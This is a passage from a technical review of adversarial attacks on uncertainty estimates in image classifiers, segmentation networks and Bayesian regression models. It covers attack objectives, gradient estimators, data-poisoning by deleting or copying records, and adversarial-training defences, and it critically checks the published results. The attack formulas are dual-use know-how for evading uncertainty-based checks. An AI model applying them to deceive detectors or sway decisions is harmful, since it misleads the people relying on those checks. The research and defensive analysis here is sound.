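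Average variance measures how far an attacker can move the uncertainty estimate, but not whether the estimate still tracks error. A second experiment by Ledda and colleagues comes closer to testing that. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. The networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, so at most 40% of their answers could be right. A perfect detector would reject the 900 CIFAR-100 images first, so after it had rejected 60% of the set, the network would have its ordinary accuracy on the images that remained.

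Without an attack, all the methods detected unfamiliar images adequately. As the perturbation limit for those images increased, the accuracy curves fell, until the methods rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. At a limit of 8/255, the stabilizing attack made the ensembles and the networks with dropout added after training fail completely. Networks trained with dropout were more robust, especially against the minimum variance attack.

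Even small attack budgets also badly damaged DUQ's ability to detect unfamiliar images. DUQ has fixed weights and measures the distance from an image's representation to a typical point for each class, so an attacker only has to move the representation towards the nearest point and doesn't have to make several weight samples agree. Larger budgets did not reduce accuracy to zero, though. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ places unfamiliar images so far from every class that an attacker struggles to bring them close.

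The attack may have taken too few steps to succeed. Its ten steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. Unless it started from a random point, it could not have used the rest of an 8/255 budget. Zeng and colleagues' attack defeated DUQ almost completely at their largest budget, so DUQ's apparent resistance here is weak evidence that it is robust.

### Are ensembles really less robust?

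This result differs from the usual ranking without an attack, where deep ensembles significantly outperform dropout on out-of-distribution inputs, according to the survey of earlier work in *VOLTA* (2026). A method can do better than another without an attack and worse under one, as function-space inference did in Feng and colleagues' tests. However, the hundredfold difference in variance is weaker evidence than it seems.

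A variance of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.01 in a probability, and $10^{-6}$ to about 0.001. When Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout alarm proposed by Feinman and colleagues, they set it to go off above a variance of 0.02. An alarm with that threshold would usually miss the attacked images with either method.

The attacker also had an easier task against the ensemble. Its five networks are fixed, so a white-box attacker can optimise the image against the same networks that make the prediction. The dropout attacker optimises against 30 random samples per step, but the prediction uses 100 new ones. Some of the remaining variance could come from that mismatch, which Däubener and Fischer describe for attacks on labels. Dropout also switches off random units whatever the image, so its predictions are likely to vary a little even when the network is very confident.

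This variance is on average 20% too low when calculated from five samples, and 1% too low when calculated from 100. That error is too small to explain the hundredfold gap by itself. The five networks may lack variety, because one perturbation has to make only five sets of predictions agree.

Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles could be more robust, but they did not test any. Galil and El-Yaniv found larger ensembles more robust than smaller ones against ACE. However, adding networks helps only if they differ. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which involves no attack, ten networks predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine of them had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. At one point on the beam, the ten predictions were close together but wrong, and the true value lay within two standard deviations of their average only 5% of the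 time. Networks that already make the same mistake are presumably easy to push in the same direction.

The mixed test is better evidence for dropout than the variances are, because it measures whether uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones. But Feng and colleagues later attacked a dropout ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same budget, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images, and completely inverted its ranking. Dropout's advantage therefore depends on details such as the dropout rate and the choice of unfamiliar images. Feng and colleagues did not test ensembles, so their results don't show which method is worse.

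Uncertainty that is hard to lower can still be inaccurate. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with Gaussian processes and other BNNs, without an attacker. Unlike the other methods, dropout often failed to become more uncertain in gaps within the training data and outside its range. Some of the variance that remains after an attack may therefore have been uninformative noise even before the attack.

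The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: an attacker with full access to five fixed networks can make them agree almost perfectly, and averaging independently trained networks does not protect their uncertainty estimates. A fair ranking would require testing ensembles of several sizes and dropout networks with similar noise, and comparing selective accuracy at each attack budget.

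### Attacks on image segmentation

The tumour example involves segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel and so produces an uncertainty map as well as an outline. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. Ledda and colleagues tested attacks on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object plus background. They added dropout to an existing segmentation network and set a budget of 2/255.

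The minimum variance attack lowered the variance overall but did less along the edges. They therefore designed an attack that removes the edges. The uniform segmentation target attack tries to give all pixels in the set $\Omega$ the same class $c$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \ln p_{\omega,c}(x+\delta)$$

Here $p_{\omega,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $\omega$. The attacker picks the class that already covers most of the image, usually background. If background covers 80% of the pixels, the attack has to move only the other 20% to that class, and their surroundings make this easier. In the examples shown, this lowered both the entropy and the variance at every pixel. A version that pushed the pixels towards a wrong label changed a large part of the image but reduced the uncertainty less.

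The attack ignores whether the prediction is right, and here it can destroy the prediction. On a tumour scan, it would aim for a map showing no tumour and no uncertain areas that would prompt a doctor to look again. Any accuracy check would reveal this attack, unlike the stabilizing attack on a whole photograph.

The 2023 evidence consists of a few example images. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues later measured the effect across the dataset with a budget of 8/255, on a network with no defence and no dropout. They averaged the entropy over the pixels of each image, which can be at most $\ln 21$, or about 3.04 nats. Over-confidence attacks reduced this average to roughly zero, and under-confidence attacks raised it above 2.5 nats for almost every image. The mean gap between the two, called the uncertainty span, was 2.64 nats, so the attacker could set the entropy to almost any value.

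For the over-confidence attacks, they combined the uniform target with the stabilizing attack, because the uniform target can raise uncertainty instead of lowering it. This happens when it pushes pixels towards the background without changing their labels, which leaves them closer to the decision boundary. They saw this in tests on a network trained to resist attacks, whose labels were harder to change.

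## Steering the whole predictive distribution

Most of the attacks so far push uncertainty as far up or down as the budget allows. An attacker may instead want a specific prediction with a specific amount of uncertainty. Someone selling a house might want a pricing model to overstate the house's value by 20% with an ordinary margin of error, since an unusual margin could prompt a human check. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) describe two attacks that can do this to both classifiers and regression models, which predict a number.

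### Two kinds of target

The first attack moves an average. The attacker chooses a function $g$ of the outcome $y$ and a target value $G^*$, then looks for an input $x'$ within the budget that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^2, \qquad \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x', D}\big[g(x', y)\big]$$

If $g$ is $y$ itself, the attack moves the predicted mean. If $g$ is 1 when $y$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, the attack moves the probability that $y$ exceeds the threshold. If $g$ is the profit from a decision, the attack moves the expected profit. An attacker can also control the variance, but because it isn't a single average, this requires setting targets for the averages of $y$ and $y^2$ together.

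This form of attack was used earlier in forecasting. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that predict distributions of future stock prices and electricity use. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) defines the attacker's objective in the same way, as the squared distance between an expected value and a chosen target. Arce and colleagues extended the idea to models that average over a posterior.

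The second attack goes after the whole predictive distribution. The attacker writes down a desired distribution $p_A(y)$ and solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[p_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', D)\big]$$

PGD+ changes the label first and lowers the uncertainty afterwards, whereas this attack pursues both with one objective.

For a classifier, the second attack includes several losses from the previous section as special cases. If $p_A$ puts all its probability on class $c$, the KL divergence is $-\ln \bar p_c$. Minimizing it gives the stabilizing attack when $c$ is the predicted class, and the auto-target attack when $c$ is the most probable wrong class. If $p_A$ gives each of $K$ classes the same probability, the divergence equals the equal-probability loss of Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues minus the constant $\ln K$. The method adds more for regression, where the attacker can choose any mean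 and spread.

### Why the gradients are hard to estimate

The gradient of the first objective is a product of two averages:

$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)\,\nabla \mu(x')$$

The attacker has to estimate both the remaining gap to the target and the slope from random samples. Using the same samples for both makes the product of the two estimates wrong on average. Suppose the true gap and the true slope are both 1, and each batch of samples is equally likely to give 2 for both or 0 for both. The product is then 4 or 0, which averages 2 instead of 1. If the attacker uses one batch for the gap and a separate one for the slope, the four equally likely products are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1. The first attack therefore draws two independent sets of samples at every step.

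The slope has a convenient form:

$$\nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x', y) + g(x', y)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

The second term describes how the outcome probabilities change with the input, so the attack works even when $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and has no useful gradient.

In the second attack the gradient contains a ratio of averages over the posterior:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[\nabla p(y \mid x', w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]}\right]$$

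Independent samples don't solve this problem, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable weight settings, which give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both probabilities rise at a rate of 0.09 as the input moves. The true ratio is 0.09 divided by 0.5, or 0.18. An attacker who draws one weight sample estimates the ratio as either 0.1 or 0.9, for an average of 0.50. With two samples the average estimate is 0.34, and with four it is 0.24. Averaging a million four-sample estimates would still give 0.24.

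More samples per estimate shrink the bias but never remove it. Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs*, met the same kind of ratio when they were choosing which experiments to run, and removed the bias with randomised multi-level Monte Carlo. The method treats the right answer as a starting value plus an endless series of corrections, one for each doubling of the sample size. In the example, the series begins

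$$0.50 - 0.16 - 0.10 - \dots = 0.18$$

The attacker cannot compute every correction, so they pick one level at random, compute only that term and divide it by the probability of having picked it. A term picked a quarter of the time is multiplied by four, so on average the estimate equals the sum of the whole series. To compute a correction, the attacker takes the estimate from all the samples at that level and subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves of those samples. Because the full estimate and the two half estimates use the same samples, much of the random error cancels.

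The cost depends on how often the attacker visits the expensive levels. If level $\ell$ uses $M_0 2^{\ell}$ posterior samples and comes up with a probability proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$, the expected number of samples per draw is

$$M_0\,\frac{1 - 2^{-\tau}}{1 - 2^{1-\tau}} \qquad \text{for } \tau > 1$$

This is about $2.2\,M_0$ for $\tau = 1.5$ and $8\,M_0$ for $\tau = 1.1$. A larger $\tau$ requires fewer samples, but the attacker divides rare corrections by very small probabilities, which makes the steps erratic. Arce and colleagues chose $\tau$ by trial. The first attack uses a fixed number of samples, equal to the total size of its two batches.

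It is unclear how much the unbiased gradient helps in practice. PGD on a BNN computes the loss of an average over a few weight samples, so its gradient has the same bias, yet PGD defeated nearly every method that Feng and colleagues tested. Arce and colleagues compared their attacks with a one-step method modelled on FGSM, so any difference in results could also come from the number of steps. A many-step attack with the biased gradient would have been a more useful comparison. When the system averages over a fixed set of weight samples, as a deep ensemble does, a white-box attacker can compute the ratio exactly and needs no correction.

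### Moving the prediction and the uncertainty separately

Bayesian linear regression has explicit formulas, which makes it a good place to see what an attacker can and can't do. In the test by Arce and colleagues, the outcome is $-1$ times the first input plus 2 times the second, plus noise with a variance of 1. For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = x^{\top}\mu_n, \qquad \text{variance} = x^{\top}\Lambda_n^{-1}x + \sigma^2$$

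Here $\mu_n$ holds the posterior means of the two coefficients, which are close to $-1$ and 2. The matrix $\Lambda_n$ measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The first part of the variance is model uncertainty and the second is data uncertainty.

Moving an input by $(2, 1)$ changes the mean by $-2 + 2 = 0$, but it can change the variance a lot. In the table, the coefficients are assumed to be exactly $-1$ and 2, and the training inputs are assumed to be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, so $\Lambda_n$ is roughly the number of data points times the identity matrix.

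| Input | Predicted mean | Variance with 10 data points | Variance with 700 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 1 | 1.20 | 1.003 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 2.30 | 1.019 |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 1.02 | 1.0003 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 1.20 | 1.003 |

The second and third rows change only the uncertainty, and the last row changes only the prediction. An attacker can therefore target the two separately, and a test that checks only the predicted mean would not flag (3, 2). With more inputs, more directions leave the mean unchanged. In a neural network the same holds only for small steps, because the directions vary across the input space.

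The variance can rise without limit as the input moves away from the data, but it can never fall below 1. An over-confidence attack can lower it very little here, since it can remove only the model uncertainty. Arce and colleagues make the more general claim that an attacker can't influence aleatoric (data) uncertainty by changing the inputs. That holds for this model because it assumes the same noise everywhere. In a classifier, data uncertainty depends on the input, which is why over-confidence attacks could bring total uncertainty close to zero.

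Raising the variance also gets harder with more data. In the paper's test, the attacker wants to quadruple the original variance while keeping the mean the same. With 10 data points, the input has to move from (1, 1) by about 4.8 along $(2, 1)$. With 700, it must end up about 46 standard deviations from the centre of the data, where any check on input range would catch it. Arce and colleagues therefore used only 10 data points for this test, and even then their attack on a point among the training data fell short of the target.

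Correlated inputs also give the attacker a way to raise uncertainty. When two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, even a large dataset leaves their separate effects uncertain. In a test with 1,000 data points and a correlation of about 0.99, the attack raised the variance but also moved the mean. For the covariance used in the test, model uncertainty grows fastest in a direction where each unit of movement shifts the mean by almost 2. Moving along $(2, 1)$ instead would have kept the prediction fixed, but model uncertainty grows about 4.4 times more slowly in that direction, so the attack would have lost most of its effect on the variance.

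Attacks on the mean are simpler. The best perturbation points along $\mu_n$, and one of length $\epsilon$ moves the mean by at most $\epsilon\|\mu_n\|_2$, or $2.24\,\epsilon$ here. The sampled version of the attack closely matched this exact solution. But the published distances don't fit the formula. The paper reports moving the mean from −0.5 to 3 with a perturbation of about 0.3, while the formula gives about 1.57 for coefficients of −1 and 2. Measuring the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 could explain the difference.

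### Wine, heating and house prices

Arce and colleagues then attacked linear models of the quality of 4,898 wines, the heating needs of 768 buildings and house prices in 20,640 Californian districts. In the first attack, they tried to move each prediction to twice the average outcome in the training data. In the second, they aimed for a normal distribution with twice the original mean and four times the original variance. The table shows how far each attack remained from its target, with budgets measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

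| Data | Mean attack: no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Distribution attack (KL): no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Heating | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The attacks on the mean clearly worked, especially on house prices. The paper also takes the KL results as evidence that the attack manipulated uncertainty, but they don't show this. For two bell curves, the divergence is

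$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{s^2}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + (\mu_A - m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the predicted mean and variance, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the attacker's targets. If an attack hits the target mean exactly and leaves the variance at a quarter of its target, the divergence is $-0.69 + 2 - 0.5 = 0.81$. The attack on house prices stopped at 0.82 and 0.89. That is what one would expect if it had moved only the mean, and with so many data points the variance could hardly have moved. In the other two datasets the gap in the mean accounts for most of the divergence before the attack, so the falls could also come from the mean alone.

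A small BNN gave clearer evidence that an attack can change both the predicted value and its spread. The network had three hidden units and predicted wine quality from eleven chemical measurements. In the paper's scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. With a budget of 0.7, the distribution attack strongly increased the predicted quality and widened the predictive distribution. The probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9.

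The winery could also try to raise its expected profit. The paper values a bottle at $\exp(y^2/100)$ minus its production cost, and an attack budget of 0.5 was enough to raise the expected profit from 1.4 to the target of 3. But even with no production cost, a profit of 3 corresponds to a quality of about 10.5, and the paper describes the scores as running from 3 to 8, so a rating agency that checked whether its predictions were possible would notice the problem.

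Limiting the size of the changes doesn't guarantee that the altered input could exist. When Arce and colleagues limited the sum of the absolute changes to 0.3, the attack altered six of a wine's eleven measurements, and two of them accounted for 86% of the total change. One of those two fell from 0.006 to −0.075. If the measurements run from 0 to 1, as the published values suggest, no wine in the data has a value that low. Arce and colleagues suggest protecting the most heavily altered measurements from tampering.

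### Digits and letters

The classification test used a BNN with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST by variational inference. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. Without an attack, the predictive entropy was mostly low for the digits and higher for the letters.

Arce and colleagues raised the network's entropy on digits by steering the class probabilities towards 10% each, and lowered its entropy on letters by steering the predictions towards certainty. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the attack on digits raised entropy so much that the network was nearly useless for telling digits from letters. The attack on letters needed larger perturbations than the attack on digits to have much effect, but with a budget of 0.5 it also nearly erased the difference between digits and letters.

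These changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a digit changes each pixel by about 0.018, whereas Feng and colleagues allowed 0.3. Their larger budget may explain why they could completely invert the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images by lowering entropy alone. The network here also had only about 8,000 weights, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

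The two attacks did about equally well on the letters, but the distribution attack did better on the digits, probably because of the shape of the objectives. For a classifier, the first attack can set $g$ to the one-hot vector for the outcome's class, whose average is the vector of class probabilities. Both attacks then steer the class probabilities, the first using squared distance and the distribution attack using KL divergence. When a prediction is confident, the squared distance to an even split is nearly flat, as entropy is, while the KL divergence still has a steep slope. An attack that uses squared distance therefore starts very slowly on a confidently classified digit. The slow start matters less for the letters because the network is less sure about them.

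A final test mixed equal numbers of digits and letters and kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy. Before the attack, accuracy was high when the system kept few images, because nearly all of them were digits. The attack sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold. Part of the drop may come from wrong labels as well as a worse ranking by entropy, because these attacks, unlike ACE, can change the predicted labels.

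Arce and colleagues also attacked the entropy of a deep ensemble by treating its networks as posterior samples, which required almost no change to the method.

### When the attacker doesn't know the model

An attacker who is unsure which model the defender uses can list several candidates, give each a probability and attack the average of their predictive distributions. The only added step is to draw a model before drawing its weights. If the attacker can see some of the defender's outputs, they can use them to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

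Arce and colleagues tested simpler cases on the wine BNN. The attacker used a substitute model to build the attack and tried to move the expected value for a bottle from about 1.4 to 3 with a budget of 0.5.

| What the attacker lacked | Remaining gap | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The network's architecture | Almost none | Nearly all |
| The 4 least predictive measurements | 0.43 | About 73% |
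| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 | About 54% |
| The 4 most predictive measurements | 1.36 | About 15% |

The paper calls the attack in the last row reasonably effective, which overstates its success. The distribution attack also transferred well in every other case. At small budgets, the attacker who lacked the four least predictive measurements did better than the attacker who knew everything. Full knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker, so the white-box search must have missed better perturbations.

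In the linear model, the attacker used the wrong prior and a different dataset from the same source. Attacks on the mean still worked well at low budgets, but no budget was enough to quadruple the variance while keeping the mean unchanged. Judging by the formulas, this may be because any decent sample from the same source gives similar coefficients, and therefore a similar mean, whereas model uncertainty depends on which inputs were in the defender's own data. The wine attack probably transferred because it mainly involved doubling the mean.

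Arce and colleagues infer that secrecy could be a partial defence. There is less reason to expect this for classifiers, because black-box ACE damaged the confidence estimates of networks whose gradients it hadn't used. Arce and the same two colleagues later proposed a defence in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*.

### Poisoning the posterior

An attacker can reach the same end by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. The inputs to the finished model then stay clean, but the posterior is wrong, and so is every prediction that relies on it. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, assume that the attacker can only delete or copy genuine records. If $n_i$ is the number of copies of record $i$, the posterior becomes

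$$p_n(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_i p(D_i \mid w)^{n_i}$$

In an unaltered dataset, every $n_i$ is 1. The attacker chooses the copy counts $n_i$ to bring this posterior close to a target distribution, again measured by KL divergence, subject to a limit on the number of changes.

One example is a trial of microcredit with 16,560 Mexican businesses. The unaltered data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. Deleting or copying 20 records, 0.12% of the data, changed the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would then have seen apparently good evidence of a benefit that the unaltered data did not support.

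Carreau and colleagues also attacked uncertainty directly, in a regression with 100 data points. Changing 25 of them doubled the standard deviation of the slope, and changing 40 nearly tripled it. Lowering it was harder, as with the letters. Changing 35 or more points reduced it by only about a quarter and also moved the slope estimate. In the linear formulas, points with extreme inputs constrain the slope, so deleting them raises the uncertainty and copying them lowers it. Such poisoning changes $\Lambda_n$ in $x^{\top}\Lambda_n^{-1}x$, whereas an attack on the input changes $x$.

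The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's prior. In a model of Boston house prices, the estimated effect of an extra room was 3.21 without an attack. An attack that assumed the defender's actual prior lowered it to 0.74, and one that assumed a wrong prior lowered it to 0.57. Attacks shifted the estimate less when the defender had a strong and accurate prior, because the data then had less influence on the estimate.

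This first method requires the attacker to specify the entire target posterior. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removes that requirement, so the attacker can specify just a mean, a variance or a decision. In a simulated regression with 200 data points, 100 deletions or copies, equal to half the dataset, raised the variance of one coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28. The coefficient's mean stayed within about 0.15 of the original.

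Changing a decision required a much smaller change to the data. In the paper's example, a regulator uses measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home needs protection against radon, a radioactive gas. Protection costs 2,000, and the expected health cost without it was 2,188. Deleting the measurements from seven homes, none in the new home's county, lowered that expected cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. The paper attributes about a fifth of this drop to a narrower predictive distribution. The health cost rises steeply with the radon level, so a model that gives less probability to very high levels also predicts a lower expected cost.

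None of these poisoning experiments involved a BNN. Carreau and colleagues consider deep networks less attractive targets because their individual weights rarely mean anything to a user. Deleting training data also takes much more computation than altering an input, because it changes the posterior, so the attacker needs new posterior samples at every step instead of reusing the same ones. For a BNN trained with HMC, that would mean repeating the most computationally intensive part of training each time.

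## Whether training against wrong labels also protects uncertainty

Researchers have published many more attacks on uncertainty than defences against them. In 2026 Ledda and colleagues asked whether an existing defence might already be enough. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right label anyway:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\Big]$$

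The inner search finds the perturbation that most harms the prediction, and the outer search adjusts the weights to withstand it. This objective does not include uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues argue that the training still protects it, so people can use robust networks off the shelf without a special defence. Obadinma and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this when ordinary adversarial training outperformed their own version designed for calibration attacks.

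### The uncertainty span

To compare networks, Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move the entropy of each prediction. The uncertainty span of an input is

$$\text{span}(x) = H(x+\delta^{\uparrow}) - H(x+\delta^{\downarrow})$$

where $\delta^{\uparrow}$ is the perturbation within the budget that raises entropy most and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ the one that lowers it most. If an attacker can push an image's entropy down to 0.1 nats or up to 1.5, its span is 1.4. The mean uncertainty span is the average over a dataset. Every attack on entropy has to work inside this range, including ACE and the random confidence attack, so one number covers them all.

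The span has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. A poor search for attacks underestimates it, which makes a network look robust. The span also depends on the scale of the network's confidence. Suppose an attacker can move the log-odds of a two-class prediction anywhere between 0.5 and 4. The entropy then ranges from 0.663 down to 0.090 nats, a span of 0.573. If the designer divides all log-odds by ten, the span shrinks to 0.019. But the labels and the order in which the system would reject its predictions don't change, so the attacker can do just as much harm to selective prediction.

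### A theorem for two classes

The theoretical argument concerns an ambiguous input $x$ that belongs to class A with probability $z$ and to class B otherwise. With unlimited data, ordinary training brings the network's output for A to $z$, because that value minimises the average loss.

Now suppose an attacker can shift the output by $\beta$. When the label is A, the attacker lowers the probability of A from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \beta$. When the label is B, the attacker lowers the probability of B from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\beta$. The average loss becomes

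$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the trained output is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy on the unattacked input rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. By the theorem, adversarial training never lowers this entropy.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that robust training makes it harder for an attacker to raise uncertainty, because doing so requires pushing the input towards the decision boundary. They also conclude that an attacker who wants to lower uncertainty has to reduce it by more, because it starts from a higher value.

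The second conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The attacker in the derivation can move the output from 0.74 to 0.54 or to 0.94. At 0.94 the entropy is 0.23 nats, which is below the 0.33 of the ordinary network before any attack. This happens for every $\beta$ between 0 and 0.5, since the attack leaves class B with a probability of $(1-z)(1-2\beta)$, which is always less than the true $1-z$. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on entropy under an over-confidence attack. The defense does help somewhat in the example, where the defended network has an entropy span of 0.46 nats, while an ordinary network whose output also moved by 0.2 would have a span of 0.61. In practice an undefended network's output would move much further, and this difference in movement probably accounts for most of the protection.

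The first conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to raise the entropy almost to its maximum. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class to 0.51 brings the entropy within 0.001 nats of the maximum. With ten classes, a prediction that gives the correct class 20% and each of the others about 9% has an entropy of 2.26 nats out of a possible 2.30.

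The derivation also assumes that $\beta$ stays fixed while the network trains, although adversarial training is meant to reduce it. If training brought $\beta$ to zero, the output would return to $z$ and the extra entropy would vanish. The formula also fails for an input that always has the same label. With $z = 1$, the second term of the loss disappears, so nothing stops the output from rising to 1, whereas the formula gives 0.8. Most photographs in the standard datasets are close to this case. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only two classes and an idealised equilibrium, and they present the theory as a guide rather than a final account.

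Its main prediction did hold up. Of the 23 defended networks they tested, 21 were less confident on clean images than their accuracy justified.

### Twenty-three defended classifiers

The networks, fifteen for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers with defences against adversarial examples. Ledda and colleagues attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 PGD steps, using the stabilizing attack to lower entropy and the equal-probability loss to raise it. The budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

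The mean span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 nats, out of a possible 2.30. This range excludes one network with a span of 0.149, a result Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because the network's design produces uninformative gradients. On ImageNet, the mean span ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats, out of a possible 6.91.

They did not measure an undefended classifier, so the test can rank defended networks but can't show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. Other experiments suggest the effect is large. With the same budget on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues completely inverted the uncertainty ranking of undefended BNNs, while nearly all the defended networks avoided complete inversion in the test on unfamiliar images below. But these two experiments used different networks, datasets and measures.

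If robust labels protected uncertainty, the networks with the highest robust accuracy should have the narrowest spans. Ledda and colleagues report a slight correlation. Across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 results, the rank correlation is about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two networks, which RobustBench names after the papers behind them, are clear exceptions. Addepalli2022 has the narrowest span, 0.335, but a robust accuracy of only 52.5%. Xu2023 has the widest span, with a robust accuracy of 63.9%.

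Under-confidence predicts the span much better. Ledda and colleagues report how far each network's average confidence on clean images falls below its accuracy. Across the same 14 networks, the rank correlation between this shortfall and the span is about 0.84. On ImageNet the two correlations are about equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Addepalli2022 is right 86% of the time, but its average confidence is about 47%. Its narrow span could therefore come largely from its compressed confidence scale, as in the example of dividing the log-odds by ten.

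In the calibration results, 14 of the 23 networks were still not over-confident on average after an over-confidence attack, and Ledda and colleagues count this as robustness. One CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 14 percentage points below its accuracy before the attack and matched it afterwards, so by this measure the attack improved its calibration. But if a user had set a fixed rejection threshold on clean images, a general rise in confidence of 14 points would let through many predictions that the system used to reject, including errors.

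### Defended networks and unfamiliar images

A better test of the claim is whether uncertainty can still be used to identify unfamiliar images under attack. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 unfamiliar ones and used entropy to tell them apart. The unfamiliar images were either MNIST digits or images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the training classes. Detecting the CIFAR-100 images is known as open-set recognition. They attacked only the unfamiliar images, to try to lower their entropy. The table gives the AUROC (the same measure as the AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing.

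| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean span | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui2023 | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| Wang2023, large | 70.7% | 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| Wang2023, small | 67.3% | 0.380 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| Gowal2021, large | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
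| Rebuffi2021 | 66.6% | 0.560 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| Xu2023 | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Five of the six networks kept some ability to recognise unfamiliar images at an attack budget of 8/255, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that adversarial training protects uncertainty. The exception, Xu2023, was the best detector of new classes before the attack and by far the worst afterwards, when it scored the new classes as more familiar than its own training classes. Four of the other five networks have robust accuracy within four points of Xu2023's, so a user could not have predicted this failure from robust accuracy.

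The same network was best at recognising digits both before and after the attack, so even the exception depends on the choice of unfamiliar images. Among the other five, the span is a poor predictor of the outcome. Gowal2021 has a much wider span than Cui2023 but did better after the attack in both tests.

Protecting an uncertainty estimate is also less useful when the estimate is poor to begin with. Even without an attack, Cui2023 was barely better than guessing at telling digits from photographs. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy is the wrong measure for images so far from the training data, because the problem there is a lack of knowledge.

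### Defended segmentation

They compared a defended network with an undefended one only for segmentation. On PASCAL VOC, the defended network had a mean span of 0.25 nats, compared with 2.64 for the undefended one. On one of the example images, the defended network's uncertainty map hardly changed under attack.

Adversarial training probably accounts for most of the tenfold difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the networks' designs. The undefended network is an older fully convolutional network, while the defended one uses the newer ConvNeXt.

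Averaging over pixels can hide damage as well. If an attack moved the entropy of a tenth of the pixels by 2.5 nats and left the rest unchanged, the span would be 0.25. That tenth might be the edge of a tumour, where a doctor most needs to be warned of uncertainty.

### What a single network can't show

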